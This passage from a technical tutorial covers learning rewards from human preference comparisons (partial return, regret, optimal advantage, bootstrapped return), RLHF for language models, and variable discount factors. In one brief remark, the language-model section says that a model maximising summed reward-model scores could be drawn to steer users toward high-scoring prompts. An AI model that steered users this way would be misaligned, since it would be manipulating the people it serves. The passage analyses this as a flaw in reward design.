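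| two steps towards the goal | −2 | 3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| two steps away from it | −2 | 7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The regret model uses the same logistic formula but replaces the partial return with negated regret. The first clip's regret is 4 lower than the second's, so the model gives the first clip a 98 per cent probability of being preferred.

If transitions are random, this formula would count an agent's bad luck as regret. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret more generally as the sum of V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) over the steps of the segment. This difference depends on the decision but not on its outcome. In the machine example, running the worn machine has a regret of 18 − 17.2 = 0.8. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, although a winning ticket has a high partial return. Using the general definition to model preferences assumes that people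 judge decisions, which is an answer to Pitis's question about what they compare.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people's preferences follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify a reward function and discount factor that yield the correct optimal policies. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in three situations.

- *Answers contain no errors.* A gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then no longer be worth taking. Occasional errors help here, because people make fewer of them when the difference is large.
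- *Trajectories can have different lengths.* Adding a constant to every reward can then change the optimal policy, as with the robot looking for the exit. But it raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same.
- *Segments have only one step.* The discount γ then has no effect on the partial return, so the answers can't reveal it.

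These theorems show what people's answers would reveal under each model, but not which model people follow. To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare segments from a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost 1 or 2, and some cells contained coins or roadblocks. The participants first learned these rewards as dollar amounts. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

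With the true rewards in both formulas, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent to the answer the person gave. Regret predicted people's answers better, but both models left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which the partial-return model can't explain.

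The choice of model made more difference to the learned behaviour. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without them, it did worse than random driving.

In another study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the interface showed each segment's true return above its clip. In some comparisons, most of the five volunteers still chose the segment with the lower return, because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. This is further evidence against partial return, but it doesn't clearly favour regret. People may dislike clumsy movement for its own sake, in which case the "true" reward function omitted something they care about.

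The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in difficult tasks. The learner also needs V⋆ and Q⋆ for every reward function it considers, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate them. More recent methods are meant to reduce these demands. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret. It accounts for future value but requires raters to know less about the environment. Contrastive preference learning fits a policy directly to regret-based comparisons without computing a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

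Partial return is still common because it is easy to fit. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for clips of robots but notes that comparisons don't identify a unique reward for each step. Its raters therefore also label the reasons for their choices.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that fitting partial returns has worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models apply a logistic function to a sum over steps. A learner that fits the partial-return formula to regret-based answers will therefore find the quantity that people really added up, and call it a reward. This quantity is the optimal advantage,

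A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

In the example with the goal five steps away, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards still goes to the goal. In general, an agent rewarded this way still acts optimally, because the best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and the agent achieves it by taking the best action at each step, whatever γ is.

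The optimal advantage is the true reward after potential-based shaping with Φ = V⋆. A step towards the goal, for example, has a shaped reward of −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0. This immediate reward contains all the information the agent needs, so the agent learns faster from it than from the true reward.

This result requires the best action in every state to earn exactly 0, but the comparisons determine the fitted advantages only up to a constant. Suppose the fitted advantages are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so one step back and one step forward earn 1 together. Without discounting, the agent can increase its return without limit by going back and forth, so it never finishes the task. An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state avoids this problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest.

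Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the fitted numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences, and the results differed in only 75. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy finished the task. When the data also included steps after the end of the task, each with a reward of 0, the highest number in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it.

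Christiano and colleagues had avoided part of this problem by giving all their tasks a fixed length. They did so for a different reason, to keep the agent from learning about the task from episodes that end when the robot falls over.

Even an exact optimal advantage doesn't transfer to new environments as well as a reward for outcomes. In the van and bridge example, it fails just as the reward for copying the policy does, because a failed attempt to cross still earns the maximum reward of 0.

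### What people believe will happen next

The regret model also assumes that the person understands the environment correctly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer a robot that moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes that the person does too, will conclude that something on the left is rewarding.

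Marklund and Van Roy propose that people instead compare segments by bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return(σ) = Σr(σ) + V(last state)

Here V is the person's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together, so it can attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken V. The robot then discards V and maximizes r using its own knowledge of the environment.

Their theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, and that a segment's effects last for only a limited time in that imagined future. Under these assumptions, if a pair of r and V fits all the person's preferences between segments, then r correctly ranks complete futures. The theorem separates goals from beliefs,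 but it assumes that the goals have the form of a reward function.

In a simulation on a grid of 25 cells, two simulated people had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to a tenth of the reward range. Knox and colleagues collected only 1,812 comparisons from real people. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. No human data yet show whether bootstrapped return predicts people's preferences better than regret does.

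Wrongly assuming this model is also safer than wrongly assuming that people judge by partial return. If people do judge by partial return, the learner can set V to 0 everywhere and still find the right reward. Assuming partial return when people also consider V can be a serious mistake, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes them, it should perhaps look for healthier ice cream.

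They construct an environment in which this confusion leads to the worst possible result. For example, suppose an agent has to wait about 100 steps in an ordinary state, then pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then reach a goal with a reward of 20, before starting again. Repeating this cycle earns (20 − 1) / 102, or about 0.19 per step. People prefer clips that end in the intermediate state to clips that end in the ordinary one, because the goal comes next. If the fitted reward for the intermediate state is therefore +1 instead of −1, the full cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. The agent stays there and actually receives −1 at every step.

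Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can recover value instead of reward. If people judge single steps from a common starting state by bootstrapped return, and the learner fits a reward for each state by partial return, the fitted reward is the value function V plus a constant. With longer segments, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

A fitted reward equal to V can do damage even though mistaking advantage for reward has been found mostly harmless. The optimal advantage of a step includes the value of the next state minus the value of the current one, so an agent gains nothing by staying in a promising state. A reward equal to V lacks this subtraction, so it rewards the agent again for every step it stays there. The damage is greatest if the real goal is hard to revisit and an unpleasant intermediate state is easy to remain in. How often real tasks have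 this structure is an open question.

### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt people to the preference model rather than the model to people. They used versions of the delivery game and taught all participants the same rewards. In one experiment, some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip. In another, some learned to calculate one of these quantities. A third experiment changed only the wording of the question. Control groups received none of these interventions.

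| What changed | People in each group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| displayed the quantity | 39 to 43 | significant | significant |
| taught people to calculate it | 10 | significant | significant |
| taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | significant | none |
| changed the question | 9 | small but significant | not significant |

The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control question asked which path the person preferred. Displaying either quantity isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that teaching people to calculate regret and then introducing a second game probably tired them out. The control group in the second game already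 followed regret fairly closely, which left little room for improvement.

Most of the changes also led to better learned reward functions, but answers from people who had learned to follow partial return led to worse ones. The researchers attribute this to the fact that preferences based on partial return can't always identify the reward function. A closer match between people and a model doesn't help if answers that fit the model contain too little information.

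A version of the game with random transitions used another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider where a path had led. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck. Small changes in an interface can therefore alter what a comparison measures in ways its designers don't expect. A learner could also deliberately ask both kinds of question. With a lottery, it could learn from judgements of outcomes that winning is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

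### Language models

Developers also train language models on comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score r̂(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x. The probability that the person prefers y₁ to y₂ is the logistic function of r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂). Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the systems trained this way.

The whole answer counts as a single action, so each segment has one step. Its partial return is just the score, since γ⁰ = 1, and the comparisons fit equally well for any γ. Training then treats each answer as a separate problem, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, even though a conversation has many turns and an answer affects what the user asks next. Knox and colleagues point out that developers don't explain this choice. If raters judge by regret, the program stays the same but the choice needs no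 explanation. The score is then an optimal advantage, which already includes the rest of the conversation, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct for any γ.

The one-step setting also hides an ambiguity in the scores. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which answer the model predicts they will prefer. This is harmless if the model only chooses between answers to that prompt. But if an agent maximises the sum of its scores over a conversation, it has an incentive to steer the user towards prompts whose scores happen to be high, although no rater judged those prompts to be better.

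Language models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common method, the model receives a reward of 0 for every token until the last, and then the score for the whole answer. With γ = 1, the return from the first token onwards equals the score, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. With a smaller γ, the return also depends on the answer's length. Suppose one answer has a score of 5 after 100 tokens and another has a score of 10 after 200 tokens. With γ = 0.99, their returns are about 1.8 and 1.3, so the shorter answer ranks higher. If we subtract 20 from both scores, which changes none of the predicted comparisons, the returns are about −5.5 and −1.3, and the longer answer ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on a constant that the raters' comparisons don't determine.

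If raters compare unfinished answers, the difference between partial return and regret matters again. Suppose two proofs are half finished, and only one divides the problem into the right cases. If the only reward comes at the end, both have a partial return of 0, but a mathematician would prefer the one that is closer to succeeding. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using regret in reasoning models because people judge partial work by imagining how it will continue and what the alternatives were.

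The same applies to an agent that works over many turns, such as one that reads files, edits a program and runs tests. Raters may prefer a segment in which the agent runs the tests because they expect it to fix what it finds. A learner that treats this preference as a reward for running tests mistakes a means for an end, and the agent may run them repeatedly. The designer also has to choose a discount across turns, and comparisons of single turns don't help with this choice if the learner fits them by partial return. The regret model could learn a reward for the whole task from the comparisons, but Knox and colleagues note that it would need the optimal advantage for each candidate reward function, which is hard to compute for a large language model. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, developers haven't yet widely adopted comparisons of multi-turn interactions, so the evidence from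 people for the regret model comes mainly from small grids.

### Written objectives and learned scores

Developers usually describe what they want in words as well as through a reward model. They give raters written guidelines, and some also write a specification of how the model should behave. The raters' comparisons show how particular people apply those words to particular answers, and the reward model approximates the comparisons.

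Each of these steps can introduce errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that raters interpret principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness with considerable freedom and often disagree. They also cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgements when they believed their answers would train a system. Raters may also be unable to rank two answers because one is more helpful and the other safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that learners should use these failures to rank as evidence of conflicting objectives instead of discarding them.

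A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another language model can use to score an answer. It makes part of the objective explicit, so one can see why an answer scored well, which a single preference doesn't show. But the total score still only approximates the objective. If a medical rubric gives one point for a correct dose and one for a polite tone, the total treats them as equally important, even if the developer's specification doesn't.

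If a reward model or grader gives a high score to an answer that violates the specification, the training algorithm still adjusts the model being trained to increase the score. The developer can treat the score as a mistake and correct it, but the model being trained can't unless the specification also affects its rewards in some other way.

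## Where a fixed discount contradicts reasonable preferences

Comparisons of short clips often contain no information about the discount factor γ, and behaviour in a single environment is compatible with every value of γ, so designers usually choose it themselves. This assumes that some value is right for the person. Pitis constructed a small example in which the preferences seem sensible but no value of γ is right.

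### The cliff example

A walker follows a cliff for ever along one of three parallel paths: high, middle and low. At each step, the walker can stay on the current path or step down to the next one, but can't climb back up. Pitis supposes that a person assigns these utilities to seven possible walks:

| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| low for ever | 100 |
| middle for ever | 0 |
| high for ever | 50 |
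| middle, then low for ever | 80 |
| high, middle, then low for ever | 70 |
| middle for one extra step, then low for ever | 70 |
| high for one extra step, then middle, then low for ever | 60 |

This person wants the walker to get down to the low path quickly. If the walker will be stuck on another path, the person would prefer the high one.

Suppose we try to express these preferences with a Markov reward and γ = 0.9. The value of staying on a path for one step is the reward for staying plus 0.9 times the value of the rest of the walk. The last two rows of the table therefore determine the rewards for staying:

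60 = R(stay high) + 0.9 × 70, so R(stay high) = −3

70 = R(stay middle) + 0.9 × 80, so R(stay middle) = −2

A walker who never leaves a path collects the same reward at every step, so the path's value is that reward divided by 1 − 0.9. This gives −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, when the values should be 50 and 0, so the middle path is wrongly ranked above the high path.

Changing γ doesn't help. The reward for staying high is 60 − 70γ and the reward for staying in the middle is 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10(1 − γ). Dividing each reward by 1 − γ gives the value of its path, so the middle path is always worth 10 more than the high path.

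Waiting one step before descending lowers the value of either path by 10. With a fixed discount, each further step of waiting lowers it by γ times as much as the step before, so never descending lowers it by 10 / (1 − γ) in total on both paths. Since the high path starts from 70 and the middle path from 80, the high path must end up lower. For the person in the example, however, never descending lowers the value by only 20 on the high path and by 80 on the middle path. To produce these totals, each further reduction must be 0.5 times the previous one on the high path and 0.875 times the previous one on the middle path.

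We can also find these two factors by offering gambles. A walker on the high path should be indifferent between waiting one step and flipping a fair coin to decide whether to descend now or never, because 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60. On the middle path, the equivalent gamble gives an 87.5 per cent chance of descending now. A fixed discount requires the two probabilities to be equal. Each gamble involves only walks from one path, so the contradiction doesn't depend on comparing walkers who start in different places.

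Pitis made up the numbers, so the example doesn't show that such preferences are common. But if these preferences are rational, a fixed discount can't represent every rational preference.

### Axioms for plans

Pitis proposes seven axioms for deciding whether the preferences are rational. The first four are a version of the vNM axioms applied to lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on what happened earlier. If they do, the designer can split states until they don't. Two histories then count as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences between policies. This may require infinitely many states.

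The other three axioms concern plans.

- *Irrelevance of unrealisable actions.* If two policies produce exactly the same behaviour from some state, the person is indifferent between them there. For example, a walker on the low path can never return to the high path, so it doesn't matter what the policy would do there.
- *Dynamic consistency.* Suppose two plans begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. The person prefers the first plan before taking the action if and only if they prefer it after taking the action, but before seeing its result. The gym-goer who discounts hyperbolically violates this axiom.
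- *Horizon continuity.* Suppose someone follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility approaches that of never switching. On the high path, waiting one, two or three extra steps is worth 60, 55 and 52.5, which approaches the 50 for staying for ever.

Pitis proves that the values in any MDP with a fixed discount below 1 satisfy all seven axioms. The cliff preferences satisfy them too, so the axioms do not imply a fixed discount.

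### A separate discount for each action

What the axioms do imply is a more general version of Bellman's equation. Let aΠ be the plan of taking action a now and following policy Π afterwards. Then there are functions R and Γ such that

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the random next state. The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix a state s and an action a. We can measure the utility of a later plan Π before taking the action, as U(s, aΠ), or after taking it, as E[U(s′, Π)].
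2. By dynamic consistency, both measures rank all later plans in the same order. Since policies can randomise, this includes lotteries over plans.
3. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same order can differ only by a positive affine transformation. So U(s, aΠ) = α + β E[U(s′, Π)], with β above zero.
4. The numbers α and β may depend on s and a, but not on Π. We call them R(s, a) and Γ(s, a).

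The variable discount Γ is therefore a conversion rate between utility measured before an action and utility measured after it. The axioms allow this rate to differ between actions, and a fixed discount is the special case in which every action has the same rate.

Pitis gives values of R and Γ for the cliff, which we can check against the person's utilities:

| Action | R | Γ | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
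| stay low | 10 | 0.9 | for ever: 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 |
| middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 |
| high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70 |
| stay middle | 0 | 0.875 | one extra step: 0.875 × 80 = 70; for ever: 0 |
| stay high | 25 | 0.5 | one extra step: 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60; for ever: 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50 |

These values reproduce all seven utilities. Other values would also work for the first three actions, but the utilities uniquely determine the values for the last two.

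A variable discount doesn't create a need for memory. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, there is one that applies the same rule at every step and depends only on the current state.

### Discounts above 1

The axioms require Γ to be positive, but not to be below 1 for every action. Suppose the high path is slippery, and half of all attempts to stay on it end on the middle path. A walker who slips then steps down to the low path, which is worth 80 from the middle. Pitis keeps the reward of 25 for each attempt to stay high but raises Γ to 1.2. If X is the utility of trying to stay high for as long as possible, then

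X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6X

so X = 73 / 0.4 = 182.5. The utility is finite because each attempt multiplies the weight of the future by 1.2 but keeps the walker on the high path only half the time, for a combined factor of 0.6. If the walker never slipped, the rewards would add up to 25 + 30 + 36 + … without limit, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

Economists already use discount factors that vary with the state and sometimes exceed 1. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) describes a well-known analysis of government spending in which a shock raises the discount factor to 1.02. The paper replaces the usual limit of 1 with a condition called eventual discounting, which requires the expected product of the discount factors to be below 1 after some number of steps, from every starting state. For example, factors that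 alternate between 1.02 and 0.9 satisfy it, because their product is 0.918. Under this condition and some standard assumptions, an optimal policy exists, and the usual methods of computing it work.

In their model, the discount depends only on conditions the agent can't influence, whereas the walker's discount depends on which path the walker chooses. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) covers discounts that depend on the state, the action and the next state, and gives an optimality result that doesn't require every discount factor to be below 1.

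Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 derived almost the same equation as Pitis, but concluded that the discount can't exceed 1. They assign a utility to every trajectory, including arbitrary sequences of steps, and assume that these utilities are bounded. A step with a discount of 1.2 would violate this assumption. If its reward isn't zero, repeating it forever gives an infinite total. If its reward is zero, repeating it n times before a trajectory worth 10 gives 10 × 1.2ⁿ, which exceeds any bound when n is large enough.

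Pitis replies that some of these sequences can't happen. A chess player can't make the same opening pawn move repeatedly in one game, so demanding a preference about such a game makes no sense. In addition, Pitis's framework assigns utilities to prospects, and a single trajectory need not have a utility.

The reply works for impossible sequences, but the slippery path raises a harder case. A walker could slip only on the twentieth attempt, which has a probability of about one in a million and a total discounted reward of about 7,700. This total grows without limit as the stay gets longer. Accepting a discount of 1.2 here means accepting unbounded totals for outcomes that could happen, as long as their probabilities shrink fast enough. Someone who rejects this can limit the discount to at most 1, as Bowling and colleagues do in their later five-axiom theorem. The original cliff example would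 be unaffected, because all its discounts are below 1.

### Varying the discount without changing plans

Strotz showed that only a fixed γ keeps plans consistent over time, but his result covers only discounts that depend on how far in the future a reward is. It doesn't rule out discounts that vary with something else.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a more general condition. They let an agent use a different list of weights at each age, and prove that its plans are consistent in every environment exactly when each list is proportional to the first one over the remaining steps. If the weights must also depend only on delay, they have to be exponential, which is Strotz's result. Otherwise they can depend on the date, for example by being 1 for every step up to a fixed date and 0 afterwards.

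Planning toward a deadline that keeps moving is inconsistent over time. In one example, an agent can stop and collect a reward at any time. The reward is 1/2 if it stops immediately, 2/3 if it stops one step later, then 3/4, and so on. An agent that only ever counts the current step and the next one plans to stop at the next step. When it gets there, it makes the same plan again, so it never stops and earns nothing.

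The walker's variable discount is consistent for the same reason a fixed deadline is. After one step on the high path, the weight on everything that remains has doubled, because Γ is 0.5. This doesn't change the order of the remaining plans, because it affects them all equally. The factor would be different on the middle path, but it would still apply equally to all remaining plans.

### The optimizing MDP

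A fixed discount can still give the right best policy. If U⋆ is the utility of acting optimally, Pitis defines the reward

R(s, a) = U⋆(s, a) − γE[U⋆(s′)]

With this reward, U⋆ satisfies Bellman's equations for an optimal value function, so the resulting "optimizing MDP" has the right optimal policy and optimal values. Pitis proves that exactly one such reward exists for each γ in [0, 1).

On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the formula gives 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for staying high and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for staying in the middle. These are the rewards that reversed the order of the two paths. The table compares the person's utilities with the values in the optimizing MDP for five walks that start on the high path.

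| Walk | Utility | Value in the optimizing MDP |
|---|---|---|
| descend to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| wait one step, then descend to low | 60 | 60 |
| wait two steps, then descend to low | 55 | 51 |
| stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |
| step down to middle, then stay there for ever | −2 | −20 |

The values are right for the best walk and for walks that depart from it only in the first step, but they start to be wrong when there is a second mistake.

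Pitis also derives a formula for the error. For a walker who stays on one path for ever, it simplifies to

true loss = loss in the optimizing MDP × (1 − γ) / (1 − Γ)

where the loss is the shortfall from the best possible result. Staying high has a loss of 70 − (−30) = 100 in the MDP, and staying in the middle has a loss of 80 − (−20) = 100. The true losses are 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20 and 100 × 0.1 / 0.125 = 80. A policy with no loss in the MDP has no true loss either. But because the conversion factor differs between policies, a smaller loss in the MDP doesn't guarantee a smaller true loss.

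This matters if training stops early. Suppose an agent begins by always staying on the high path, then learns to step down to the middle path, and later learns to continue to the low path. Its value in the optimizing MDP rises from −30 to −20 and then to 70, so each stage looks like progress. But the person's utility falls from 50 to −2 before rising to 70. If training ends after the second stage, the agent's policy is worse for the person than the one it started with.

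### Best policy or policy ordering

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mainly require a reward function to reproduce the whole policy ordering. In a complex robotics problem, for instance, training usually doesn't find the best possible policy, so the designer needs the reward to rank the policies that training does find. Skalse and Abate also point out that asking only for the best policy makes the question of what rewards can express rather trivial, because every deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for some Markov reward.

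However, a full ordering requires the person to rank vast numbers of policies that nobody will ever use. If the agent can reliably find the best policy, the order of the others has no effect on the final behaviour, so the designer can order them in a way that makes learning easier.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls a reward function correct if its optimal policy is the target policy. Of about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and lava, about 5,000 were correct, and an agent learned the target policy much faster with some of these than with others. The paper then uses linear programming to search for a correct reward that makes the best action in each state clearly better than the next best and keeps the target policy optimal even at low discount factors. Over 100,000 steps, an agent trained on the resulting reward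 preferred the right action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 for the standard reward.

These results come from small problems in which an agent can find the optimal policy. A designer could set an intermediate requirement, asking for the right order only among policies that training might plausibly produce. The optimizing MDP would fail this intermediate requirement on the cliff if an agent might get stuck on the middle path.

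### White's variable discount

Before Pitis, White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a variable discount for practical reasons. White separates the environment, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, from the task. Two robots can then share a model of the same office, although one has to go to the kitchen and the other to the conference room. A task has four parts:

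- the set of policies to consider
- a reward for each transition
- a discount between 0 and 1 for each transition
- an "interest" function that sets how much each state matters

The return multiplies each reward by all the discounts that come before it:

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

A discount that varies by transition can be used to describe tasks that end and tasks that continue within the same formalism. A discount of 0 on the last transition of an episode excludes all later rewards from that episode's return. The agent can then go straight back to the start for another episode, and the designer doesn't need to add an artificial final state.

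White shows that the discount has to depend on the transition rather than on the state alone. Suppose an agent moves along a chain of three states and loses 1 point per step. The episode ends when the agent moves right from state 3, which returns it to state 1, so this transition has a discount of 0. If the designer instead assigns that discount to state 1, moving left from state 2 into state 1 also appears to end the episode, and the agent values this move at −1, as if it had finished the task.

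In a larger example, a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger. It loses 1 point for most steps and a little more for turning, and the penalty for a turn doubles with a passenger on board. White compared different discounts for the moment of pickup.

| Discount at pickup | Resulting behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | faces a useful direction at pickup and delivers the passenger | −7.7 |
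| 0 | minimises turns before pickup, makes more turns afterwards, and delivers the passenger | −8 |
| 0, attached to the state | stays near the pickup point and never delivers the passenger | keeps falling |

A discount of 0 makes the taxi ignore everything after the pickup when planning it, while 0.1 gives later penalties enough weight to affect which way the taxi faces.

White proves that standard methods for estimating the value of a policy still work with variable discounts, as long as the policy keeps reaching some transitions with a discount below 1. Pitis describes the axioms as a normative justification for a slightly more general version of White's approach, in which discounts may exceed 1, but leaves a full analysis of learning algorithms for that version to future work.

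The designer also has to decide how to give the agent the discount, and Bowling and colleagues describe two options. The agent can receive rewards and discounts as separate signals, or rewards that the designer has already multiplied by all the earlier discounts. The second option suits an agent that adds up its rewards, but each reward then depends on the path taken so far. On the cliff, the tenth step on the high path would earn much less than the first.

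### Two roles of the discount

In the taxi example, White chose the discount of 0.1 because it helped the agent learn, and judged the behaviour by its total reward. The discount doesn't mean that anyone thinks what happens after the pickup matters only a tenth as much. But in the cliff example, the discounts do express what the person wants.

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using the discount to define the objective and using it to control how strongly an algorithm relies on its own estimates of the future. Most algorithms update the value of a state using their current estimate for the next state, so errors spread between states. A lower γ reduces the effect of these errors but makes the algorithm neglect later rewards. If the designer wants a high undiscounted total, the best γ for training depends on the algorithm and the amount of data. Xu and colleagues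 used γ for the second purpose when they chose it by validation.

Whether γ is part of the task or only an algorithm setting depends on how the designer would measure success. If the designer would use a measure without γ, such as total reward, γ can be tuned freely. Otherwise, tuning it changes the task.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how the discount factor γ can change the task by accident. An agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. Suppose both choices bring it back to the start after five steps, and the larger reward comes on the fifth. The agent prefers the larger reward only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84. If a designer sets γ to 0.8 just to make learning more stable, the agent will choose the smaller reward and earn half as much as it could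 in the long run.

Wang and colleagues let an algorithm learn a different discount for each state, between 0.900 and 0.999. The obvious method, adjusting the discount to make the algorithm's value estimates more consistent with each other, can fail because the algorithm can also reduce the inconsistency by giving less weight to the future, without learning anything useful about the states. In one test, the discounts became almost identical across states. In a variant that checked the discount on separate data, the average discount fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments.

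The method compares each one-step estimate with rewards over several steps, calculated with a separate reference discount, so the algorithm can no longer improve its score just by lowering the discount. On a simulated humanoid, the method raised the average total reward from about 5,371 to 6,908. In a task of reaching goals while avoiding hazards, it reduced the average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, though results varied widely between runs. It also beat a fixed discount in a four-week test on the live recommendation system of a Chinese logistics company. The theorems cover only small problems with a discount function that doesn't change during learning.

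Wang and colleagues measure success by total reward and other outcomes, so these learned discounts are algorithm settings. A similar method could not recover the 0.5 and 0.875 in the cliff example, because those numbers depend on the person's preferences, not on how reliably an algorithm can predict rewards.

Some recent work includes the variable discount in the problem definition. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats it as a state variable with its own update equation. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies general discounting together with risk sensitivity.

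### Average reward for endless tasks

For tasks without a natural end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, Naik and colleagues instead recommend maximising the average reward per step, which doesn't require choosing γ. In their two-choice example, the average is 1/5 for the immediate reward and 2/5 for the delayed one, so the agent should choose the delayed reward.

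One objection to discounting is that a policy's discounted value depends on the state, so one policy may be better from some states and another from others. In a small MDP this causes no difficulty, because some policy is best from every state. But a neural network of limited size can't represent every policy, and usually none of the policies it can represent is best from every state. The "best available policy" is then undefined until the designer decides how much weight to give each state.

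The designer could count only the starting states, but an agent in an endless task may never return to them. Naik and colleagues find it more natural to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The discount then drops out, because

average discounted value = average reward / (1 − γ)

and every γ ranks the policies in the same order. Their claim that discounted reinforcement learning is "not an optimization problem" therefore depends on rejecting a fixed weighting of states. A designer who particularly cares about the period after launch has a reason to count the starting states, and the discounted objective is then well defined.

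Raising γ towards 1 is an indirect way to maximise average reward. In every finite MDP, there is a threshold above which a policy that is optimal for γ also has the highest average reward. In the example with two choices, the threshold is about 0.84. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer may not know. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

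Average reward also has a serious limitation, because it ignores anything temporary. In the machine example, repairing the machine today or in a thousand days gives the same average of 2 a day. On the cliff, every walk that eventually reaches the low path has the same average, so average reward can't express the person's wish to get there quickly. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes that the average doesn't show which individual states are more desirable and may not even exist without further assumptions.

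A second criterion can break such ties. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if its expected total reward eventually becomes and stays higher. After n days, repairing the machine at once has earned 2n − 2, while running it for one day and then repairing it has earned 2n − 3. The first policy stays ahead by 1, so it ranks higher even though the averages are equal.

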